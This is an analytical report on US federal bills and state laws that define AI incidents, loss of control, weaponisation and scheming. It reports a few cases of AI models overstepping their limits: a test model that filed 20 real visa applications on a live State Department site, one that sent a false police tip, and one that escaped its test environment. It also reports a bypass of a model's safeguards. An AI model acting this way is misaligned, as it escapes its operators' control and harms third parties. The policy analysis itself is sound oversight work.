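# Loss of control and weaponisation in US AI policy: how adverse AI incidents are defined and measured

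## The federal bills and state laws that name these risks

In 2025, legislators in the United States began writing loss of control and weaponisation, among other kinds of AI incident, into bills and state laws. Loss of control means, broadly, that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Weaponisation means that a hostile actor uses an AI system, or something the system provides, to cause harm. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to report certain severe incidents to the state. Congress has passed no such law, although its members proposed at least six bills on the subject between September 2025 and September 2026. One of them, S. 2938, would have the Department of Energy test the largest AI models and collect data on how likely "adverse AI incidents" are.

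### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards, which is why several of the texts treat theft of the weights as an incident in itself.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so it can carry out a task over many steps. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting outside systems. In red-team testing, people act as attackers and try to get past a model's safeguards before real attackers do. One of their techniques is jailbreaking, which uses inputs designed to make the model ignore its restrictions.

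Most of the laws and bills identify a frontier model by the computing used to train it, usually with a threshold of 10^26 operations (individual additions, multiplications and the like). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach it. Legislators like this threshold because a developer can calculate before training whether a model will reach it, and because it doesn't require agreement on a test for dangerous abilities. It also leaves out universities and most small companies. But computing is only a proxy for capability, and as training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model while staying below the threshold.

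### Executive order 14110 (2023)

President Biden's executive order 14110, signed in October 2023, brought these categories into federal policy. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly capable model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. For example, the model might make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception or obfuscation. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and their red-team results. The order set 10^26 operations as the general reporting threshold until the Commerce Department chose another.

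President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct under the title *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The order addressed what a model could do, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Later texts cover much the same dangers but define them in terms of incidents. These texts are harder to draft because they must define an incident exactly enough for someone to tell when one has happened, whereas a tester can measure an ability on demand.

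### S. 2938 and its testing programme (2025)

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The bill's term "adverse AI incident" covers loss of control, weaponisation risk, threats to critical infrastructure, some social and economic harms, and "scheming", in which an AI system deceives the people who design or operate it.

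The bill applies to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. It also covers developers who have only taken steps to start a training run, and it has no revenue threshold. Developers would have to take part in a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at the Department of Energy, which already runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories. If the Energy Secretary asked, they would also have to hand over whatever the programme needs, including source code, training data and model weights.

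Under S. 2938, nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting those two duties. Deployment means making the system available outside the developer's custody, by sale, open release or otherwise, so the ban does not cover a model that a company uses only in-house. Breaching the ban or either duty would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. However, the bill sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release; that would have to come from a later law. A developer that took part and supplied everything the Secretary asked for could still release a model after receiving an alarming test report.

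The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. It would then run standardised, classified tests to "systematically collect data on the likelihood of adverse AI incidents" for each system. Its red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated malicious actors, and the department would arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations where feasible. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks found. The department would also advise Congress on whether AI might reach "artificial superintelligence" and on options for government control, including nationalisation.

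The Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, covering standards, certification, licensing, the monitoring of computing hardware and perhaps a new agency. If the department took the full 90 days allowed to start the programme, the first plan could draw on about nine months of testing. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

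S. 2938 does not require developers to report incidents. The Secretary could request records of past failures as information necessary to the programme, but a developer whose model escaped from a sandbox would not have to tell anyone unless asked. In its press release for the bill, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Senator Hawley's office describes the programme as "tracking AI safety concerns" and promises "real transparency". The tracking would consist mainly of tests, and because the testing is classified, the transparency would be towards the department rather than the public.

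The Senate referred the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day it was introduced. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page for the bill still listed that referral as the latest action.

### The three state laws

On the same day in September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the first state law on frontier models to take effect. It relies on disclosure rather than the government testing used in S. 2938. Developers publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

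*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) sets out the timetable. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York has already opened registration. SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

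### Federal proposals in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises its aims as working with companies to harden government and private computer systems, protecting American technology from theft and reducing burdensome regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step.

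Later that month, two House members proposed texts that address incidents more directly. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they share information about certain risks or, after notifying the government, jointly delay a release. Those risks include humans losing the ability to oversee or disable an AI system, and weaponisation by listed foreign states. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), written by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would fill a gap in S. 2938 by requiring developers to report any "reportable activity" to the Commerce Department. The term covers actual harm, some near misses, and worrying behaviour and capabilities. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

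In July a model that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment, and an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face, followed. Within days Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch." The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in emergencies, including a loss of control. Ignoring such an order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

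The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, came out in the same week and is the most elaborate of the House bills. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone measure drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The bill borrows the states' term "critical safety incident" but defines it more broadly and lists loss of control as a separate entry in the definition.

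The FRONTIER Act sets different requirements for "large" and "very large" developers. A large developer has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check every year that it does. For a very large developer, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also judge whether the framework is good enough. They would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. That requires some estimate of how probable a catastrophe is, which is close to the figure that S. 2938 would have the Energy Department collect.

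The bills also differ on who can change the computing threshold. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary may propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official raise the threshold by regulation. Neither agency could lower it alone, even though better training methods would be a reason to do so. The AI Incident Reporting Act sets no number and would instead have the Commerce Secretary choose "capability or other thresholds" within 180 days.

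Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also chose a test based on capability rather than computing power in the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. A separate incident database would be voluntary. The bill's definition of a frontier model closely follows the one in executive order 14110, and one clause directs the agency to use resources provided under that order, which had been revoked more than a year earlier.

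Warner tried again on 29 September 2026 with a second bill, which would create an AI Safety Board that could set enforceable standards, and would make incident reports compulsory. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent and that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He was working on his own catastrophic risk bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and he wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

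Anthropic circulated its own draft bill confidentially in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. The state laws contain the only mandatory incident-reporting requirements designed for frontier AI, so a federal law that overrode them without imposing an equivalent duty would leave no such requirements in place.

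### The White House Accord

The President met AI executives at the White House while the Senate was declining to take up Warner's bill. The resulting White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Roll Call reported that the signed text makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and states that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

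None of these reported commitments defines loss of control, weaponisation or any other category of incident. Definitions could still come with the minimum standards for internal controls. Those standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the six companies have until 31 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). A White House AI framework was still secret in early October, when Democrats were pressing for answers, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

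The Accord's title could cause confusion with S. 2938. Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explain in *What's In A Name?* that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. S. 2938 defines "artificial superintelligence" much more narrowly, as AI that works autonomously for long stretches, matches or exceeds people at most tasks, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control.

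### What is in force in December 2026

| Text | Origin | Its term for the event or risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order 14110 | President Biden, October 2023 | Dual-use foundation model | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 53 | California, September 2025 | Critical safety incident | In force |
| RAISE Act | New York, December 2025 | Critical safety incident | Law, effective 1 January 2027 |
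| SB 315 | Illinois, July 2026 | Critical safety incident | Law, effective at the start of 2027 |
| S. 2938 | Senate, September 2025 | Adverse AI incident | Bill |
| Latta amendment | House, June 2026 | Covered AI security risk | Proposed amendment |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House, June 2026 | Reportable activity | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | House, July 2026 | Critical safety incident | Bill |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Senate, July 2026 | AI safety incident; AI security incident | Bill |
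| "Kill switch" bill | House, July 2026 | Loss of control, as a ground for shutdown | Bill |
| AI Safety Board bill | Senate, September 2026 | Safety or security incident | Bill; Cruz blocked a quick vote |
| White House Accord | President and six companies, September 2026 | None reported | Voluntary |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

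Until Congress acts, federal agencies can rely only on general-purpose statutes, which can be imprecise. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call reported that the controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

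## What counts as an AI incident

The laws and bills in the table above use different terms for what they regulate, and the terms do not cover the same things. A 2026 case described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) shows how much they differ. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

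S. 2938 would class this as an adverse AI incident because the model operated outside the scope its operators intended. It would not be a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, since it injured nobody and involved no known deception of the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, the classification depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define.

### Harm, behaviour, capability, near miss and risk

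Legislators use "incident" and related terms for at least five kinds of thing. For example, if an AI agent shuts down a city's water pumps and people go without water, that is a harm. If the agent logs in to the pumps' control system after its operator told it to stay out, that is a behaviour, whether or not anything breaks. If testers find that the agent's underlying model can write code to stop the pumps, that is a capability. If the agent sends the stop command while the pumps happen to be offline for maintenance, that is a near miss. If a hostile group might one day use the model against a water utility, that is a risk.

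Harms, behaviours, capabilities, near misses and risks cannot all be counted in the same way. Harms and behaviours usually happen at a particular time, but a capability lasts as long as the model does, so a tester can date only its discovery. To call an event a near miss, someone has to judge what would have happened with worse luck. A risk is an estimate. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, treats risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences.

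Some definitions merge several of these. One example is in the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. The guidebook defines an AI incident as an event that is caused by undesirable or unexpected behaviour of an AI system and leads to "immediate or potential harm to people or property". A company that used this definition would count deaths and close calls in the same total.

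Texts also differ on whether the AI system must have caused the incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from their misuse, malfunction or unintended actions ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies), defines a narrower category called a "control incident". This happens when an agent, without instructions, does something significant that breaches the limits its operator set on the task or undermines human oversight. Actions that an attacker directed do not count. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, and it makes no difference that they did no damage.

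### The six parts of "adverse AI incident"

S. 2938 defines an adverse AI incident as an incident relating to an AI system that "involves" any of six things, only one of which is plainly a harm.

| Part | What it covers | Kind of thing |
|---|---|---|
| (A) | A "loss-of-control scenario", such as ignoring instructions or subverting shutdown | Mostly behaviour |
| (B) | A risk that a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government will weaponise the system | Risk |
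| (C) | A threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure | Risk, or a near miss if damage almost followed |
| (D) | "A significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" | Harm, usually gradual |
| (E) | "Scheming behavior", meaning deception of the system's designers or operators | Behaviour |
| (F) | An attempt to carry out an incident of any kind in (A) to (E) | Behaviour or near miss |

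None of the six parts of the definition of an adverse AI incident mentions death, injury or property damage. A death caused by an AI system would therefore count only if it fitted one of the parts for another reason, such as the system ignoring its instructions. However, a chatbot that ignored an instruction to answer in French would arguably fall under part (A).

The bill does not define "incident", which makes part (B) unclear, because a risk of weaponisation is not an event and may exist for every capable model from the day its training ends. The Energy Department could resolve this by reading "incident" strictly, as an event that involves a risk of weaponisation. A terrorist group's purchase of stolen model weights would then count, but the mere existence of a model that such a group could misuse would not. The department might equally treat (B) as an instruction to measure how dangerous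 a model would be in hostile hands, which is closer to what red teams do and would mean counting a capability as an incident.

Part (F) adds to the problem by covering attempts, because it is unclear what an attempt to carry out a risk would be. The drafters probably meant an attempt to weaponise a system, but (B) names only the risk of weaponisation. The bill's definition of scheming already includes "attempting to subvert oversight mechanisms or shutdown mechanisms", so (F) also covers attempts to attempt this. The bill does not specify who must make the attempt. If it is the AI system, testers would need a way to tell an attempt from an error, since the same blocked command could be either.

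Part (D) joins three harms with "and", so read literally, it covers an incident only if it erodes civil liberties, competition and labour markets together. A system that let a police force track every resident of a city would not qualify if it did not affect competition or labour markets. The drafters used "or" elsewhere in the definition, which gives this reading some support. In part (C), for example, a threat to either safety or reliability is enough. However, the bill's instructions for the report to Congress list threats to economic competition and the undermining of civil liberties as separate items, which suggests that any one of the harms should be enough. Replacing "and" with "or" in part (D) would remove the ambiguity.

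Changing the conjunction would not help with attribution, because the department would have to collect data on the likelihood of adverse incidents "for a given advanced AI system". If wages in an occupation fall while employers are using several companies' models, no laboratory test of one model can show how much of the fall that model caused. A tester could measure something related, such as how many of the occupation's tasks the model can do, but that would again be a capability.

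### How the other definitions compare

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill use nearly the same list of critical safety incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act bill uses "reportable activity" as its main term instead of "incident". Representative Moran introduced that bill on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The European Union's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", and the OECD distinguishes an incident, in which harm occurs, from a hazard, in which harm could occur.

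| Term | What counts | Is harm required? | The visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident, SB 53 | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, if death or bodily injury results; harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises; loss of control that causes death or bodily injury; a model's deception of its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, if this shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes, except for deception | No |
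| Critical safety incident, FRONTIER Act bill | The same list, without the condition of death or injury for weights and loss of control | Only for a catastrophic risk that materialises | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" |
| Reportable activity, AI Incident Reporting Act bill | Signs that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive people, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access; theft of weights, or a credible attempt at it, by people or the model; capabilities that could seriously aid cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; an unprompted ability to speed up AI research, with serious implications for security; certain near misses; anything the Commerce Secretary adds | No | Arguable |
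| Serious incident, EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious damage to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment | Yes, counting a breach of rights as a harm | No |
| AI incident, OECD | An event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of legal duties protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment | Yes | Probably not |
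| AI hazard, OECD | An event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an AI incident | No | Yes, if harm was plausible |

The two definitions of a critical safety incident differ most when someone steals a model. If a developer discovered that hackers had copied a model's weights, the FRONTIER Act bill would require it to report the theft within 72 hours. Under SB 53, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, which could happen years later and in a country where the developer has no staff.

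Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, object to requiring confirmed harm. They argue that a trigger without that requirement makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and no single party can see both the dangerous event and its consequences. They compare such a trigger with the International Health Regulations, which require governments to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. The theft of a frontier model's weights meets the three conditions reasonably well.

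The EU definition is based on outcomes. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. If an AI system cut off a city's power for a week and engineers then fully restored it, the outage might not qualify under that heading, although any deaths it caused would count under another. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined and that industry has widely criticised them. Gomez and colleagues find the fundamental-rights heading especially hard to use, because a developer would have to identify every relevant legal duty and then translate each one into something it can observe in its data.

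The European Commission (2025) restated the definition in draft guidance on reporting incidents involving high-risk systems, which the Act regulates according to how people use them. Freshfields points out that the guidance does not cover the separate duty to report serious incidents that applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These providers most closely resemble the frontier developers in the American texts.

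Perset and Aranda drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks and legal instruments, and the OECD's *Name it to tame it* describes more than 18 months of deliberation over the resulting definitions. Their division between actual and potential harm is the clearest in the table. They also define tiers of severity: serious incidents, serious hazards, and "disasters" that disrupt a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. But the hazard category is very wide, covering both near misses and AI-related risks that could lead to an incident.

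Except for those in part (D), the OECD would class the events that S. 2938 calls adverse AI incidents as hazards unless they led to harm. A federal count of adverse AI incidents and an OECD count of AI incidents could therefore move in opposite directions in the same year, for example if models acted against their operators' instructions more often but did less damage.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

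The best-known numbers in these texts come from the definition of catastrophic risk, which SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill share almost word for word. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

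- helps someone create or release a weapon of a listed kind;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries count together toward a threshold of more than 50, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would meet it, but 50 deaths alone would not. Casualties and property damage count separately, so an attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $950 million of property would fall short on both measures, even though most people would call it a catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues found the same weakness in the severity scales they tested. Two of their cases scored at the middle level in several categories of harm, and the scales had no way to combine the scores.

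Both texts include intangible property in their measure of property damage. The FRONTIER Act bill excludes any loss in the value of equity, so a $5 billion fall in a company's market value after a cyberattack would not count towards the threshold, though the cost of destroyed data might. SB 53 has no such exclusion, so the developers it covers have a harder valuation to make.

A model only has to contribute materially to the harm, not be its sole cause, but neither text defines "materially". The contribution looks material if the model saved attackers a year of work that they lacked the resources to do, and immaterial if they would have succeeded anyway and it saved them an afternoon. Between those cases, a developer would have to estimate what the attackers could have done without the model, often knowing very little about who they were.

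The exception for public information narrows the definition further by excluding risk from a model's output if the same information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The exception covers a model that recites a page from a chemistry textbook, but probably not one that gathers facts from 40 papers and corrects a mistake in an attacker's procedure, because nobody had published the corrected procedure. Since the source cannot be another foundation model, a developer also cannot qualify for the exception by arguing that a competitor's chatbot would have given the same answer. Both texts also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, as well as harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially to that harm.

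SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The FRONTIER Act bill adds cyber weapons and replaces the expert standard with assistance that is not publicly available. The bill's standard is less demanding in one respect, because the assistance need not be expert-level.

The point at which a risk becomes an incident is less clear. Both texts cover harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose a developer had foreseen that a particular misuse could kill 100 people, and an attack of that kind kills 30. One reading is that the risk has materialised and the 30 deaths are the resulting harm. Another is that the risk materialises only when more than 50 people die. The second fits the 50-death threshold better, but the first is not absurd, and a developer facing penalties for failing to report would want to know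 which applies. A literal reading of "foreseeable" would also exclude a disaster that nobody could have foreseen.

### Linked events and continuing harms

Thresholds exclude incidents that fall just below them, and the words "a single incident" make this problem worse. Suppose an AI agent, running without human oversight, breaks into 40 companies through the same software flaw over two months, and each company loses $100 million. The total is $4 billion, four times the threshold, but each loss is only a tenth of it. Gomez and colleagues note that SB 53 has no provision for adding such events together. If a court treated them as 40 incidents, none would be large enough to count as a catastrophic risk that had materialised. The injury-based triggers would not apply either, because nobody was hurt. The result would be the same under the FRONTIER Act bill unless the attacks also amounted to a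 loss of control.

European rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, by contrast, require financial firms to combine related technology incidents that share a root cause. If American law combined the 40 break-ins in the same way, the running total would pass $1 billion with the eleventh, when a report could still help to prevent the other 29. The European rules also use much lower thresholds, including financial losses above €100,000, more than 100,000 affected clients and a duration of over 24 hours.

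There must be a limit on which events can be added together. If "the same model" counted as a shared root cause, every small harm involving a widely used model would go into one total, which would eventually cross any threshold. Gomez and colleagues try to prevent this by distinguishing technical, capability-related and contextual causes, with a different time window for each. The OECD's phrase "series of events" also allows events to be added together, but sets no limit on how long a series may last.

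Some harms don't occur as separate events. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. No single conversation has to be severe, and the pattern has no starting date. Gomez and colleagues argue that a trigger based on the presence of such harm would always be on, and so useless as an alarm, while a trigger that ignored it would miss a large problem. They propose treating it as banks treat fraud, by agreeing on categories, measuring the normal rate, and raising an alarm when the rate moves abnormally.

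The erosion of labour markets or civil liberties mentioned in S. 2938 is this kind of continuing harm. Counting its occurrences makes little sense, but economists can at least try to measure year-to-year changes in wages or hiring.

The evidence behind these criticisms is modest. Gomez and colleagues applied their own eight-step framework to ten incidents, judging at each step whether the incident would raise an alarm. Five reached the highest level, two produced a lesser alert and three dropped out. They acknowledge that different assessors might have judged some incidents differently. They did not apply SB 53 or the EU Act to these incidents, so their criticisms of those laws rest mainly on the laws' wording, which is enough to support the criticism about the missing rule on linked events.

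### The near-miss clause

The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act covers only some near misses. A developer would have to report one if an incident or harm of a type listed elsewhere in the definition was "reasonably likely to occur", would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was avoided "only because of" something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards, controls or mitigations. The bill's examples are a third party's conduct, a user who lacked the ability or intent to do harm, and other good luck.

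Suppose an engineer leaves a covered model's weights in an unprotected online folder for a week. The company later discovers the mistake and finds from its records that no outsider opened the folder. Nobody stole the weights or tried to, so the bill's provision on theft does not apply. The near-miss clause would apply if theft was reasonably likely during that week and would have posed a serious risk, because only luck prevented it. The company would then have seven days to report.

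If the engineer makes the same mistake but the company's nightly security scan finds the open folder after three hours and locks it, the clause does not apply, because a control that the developer had put in place ended the danger. The company does not have to disclose what happened.

The distinction makes sense because safeguards routinely block dangerous requests, and reporting every success would make the important reports hard to find. When harm is avoided only by luck, nothing the developer had built would have stopped it. But the Commerce Department would never learn how often only a developer's last safeguard prevented harm. A company whose nightly scan caught 50 exposed folders in a year would have a serious problem with its staff's habits but nothing to report under this clause.

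The word "only" gives developers another way to argue that an event was not an incident. In the week-long case, the company could argue that the folder's long, random address was a security measure that helped to keep strangers away. If regulators accepted that, almost any near miss could fall outside the definition, since most systems have at least one control that helped to some extent. Commerce could address this in the guidelines that the bill requires, for instance by counting only safeguards that would have been sufficient on their own.

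According to Hoefer, voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines a control near miss differently, as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The definition does not exclude cases that a safeguard caught. Aviation is closer to this approach. Under international rules, its investigators examine near misses on a no-blame principle, according to Gomez and colleagues.

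### How broad a definition should be

One objection to wide definitions is that regulators will receive too many trivial reports. The twenty unprocessed visa applications did no harm, and an agency that received thousands of such reports might overlook a report of a stolen model. But the applications also showed that a model under test, when it met an obstacle, had gone to a live government website without anyone at the company telling it to. Hoefer argues that one strange event is easy to dismiss, while a collection of them can show which control failures recur and which safeguards catch them.

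Gomez and colleagues also argue that developers are usually the only people who can see a dangerous event before it does harm, and that they have the least incentive to report it. Outsiders can see the harm but often not the event that led to it. A definition that covers only events that have already caused harm therefore leaves out most of what only developers know.

How broad a definition can reasonably be depends on its purpose. In S. 2938, the definition sets what the Energy Department is to measure. The bill requires no incident reports, so a broad definition would not burden anyone with excessive reporting, but it could make the measurement meaningless. Suppose a model steps outside its instructions once in every 10,000 tasks, and testers run it on 100,000. If the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one lapse is 1 − (0.9999)^100,000, or about 99.995%. The "likelihood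 of an adverse AI incident" would be close to 100% for this model and for much safer ones too, so Congress would learn almost nothing from it. The department could avoid this by reporting each part of the definition separately, with a rate per task and a scale of severity, which the bill permits but does not require.

Under the FRONTIER Act bill, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Late reports could cost up to $1 million a day. If the definition of an incident is vague, a cautious company will report everything, and a less scrupulous one will interpret it so that it need not report at all.

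The reporting period also starts only when the developer learns of the incident. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and that the police heard about it in early October. Even if the tip had been a critical safety incident, a 72-hour rule would not have shortened the two months before anyone noticed.

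Moran's bill partly answers the complaint about trivia by instructing the Commerce Secretary to describe the reportable categories clearly and to "minimize unnecessary ambiguity, duplication, and undue reporting burden". This leaves the hardest drafting to regulators. The seven-day deadline runs from when the developer knows or reasonably believes that a reportable activity "has occurred", which is especially hard to apply to capabilities because they are not events. Commerce would have to decide whether a developer should report a capability once, with every new model, or whenever a test finds that it has increased.

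A graded system would ease the trade-off between missing incidents and receiving too many reports. The framework that Gomez and colleagues tested sorts events into those that need an urgent response, those that need only an alert, and those that can be set aside. The visa applications might produce an alert, and stolen weights an urgent report. The FRONTIER Act bill has only a rudimentary form of grading, a separate deadline for imminent danger. Every other critical safety incident has the same 72-hour deadline, whether a foreign intelligence service has stolen the weights or an agent has briefly escaped its sandbox. Whether the sandbox escape counts at all depends on what "loss of control" means, and the bill's rulemaking section does not expressly tell the Commerce Department to define the term.

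## How policy texts define loss of control

S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of seven things. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, because the bill counts any "model, program, or tool within the field of artificial intelligence" as an AI system. The term could therefore apply even to a spam filter, although the Energy Department would test only systems above a computing threshold.

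### The seven limbs of the S. 2938 definition

Lawyers call each alternative in such a definition a limb. The table pairs each limb with an ordinary software fault that would satisfy or nearly satisfy it.

| Limb | What the system does | An ordinary fault |
|---|---|---|
| (A) | Behaves contrary to its instructions or programming | A spam filter blocks a client whom the office manager told it to let through |
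| (B) | Deviates from rules that designers or operators have set | A scheduling assistant with a rule about office hours confuses two time zones and books a meeting for 3 a.m. |
| (C) | Alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation | A purchasing program restores its default settings after a crash and so removes a spending limit |
| (D) | Operates beyond the scope that designers or operators intended | A program that indexes a company's website follows a link and starts copying another company's |
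| (E) | Pursues goals different from those that designers or operators intended | A video service's recommender, meant to please viewers, promotes whatever they click on, including videos they regret watching |
| (F) | Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | A frozen program ignores the stop command, if "subverts" includes accidents |
| (G) | Otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity" | Probably nothing small; a fault in grid software that blacked out a whole country might |

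Limbs (A) and (B) overlap, because a rule is a standing instruction. Limb (A) also mentions programming, but engineers do not write a large model's behaviour line by line, so there is no program to compare that behaviour with. In practice, the test is whether the model followed its instructions.

Limb (C) depends on authorisation but does not specify who must give it. Suppose an operator lets an agent edit its own settings file and the agent raises its spending limit. The operator could deny approving the change, while someone else could reply that the access implied approval.

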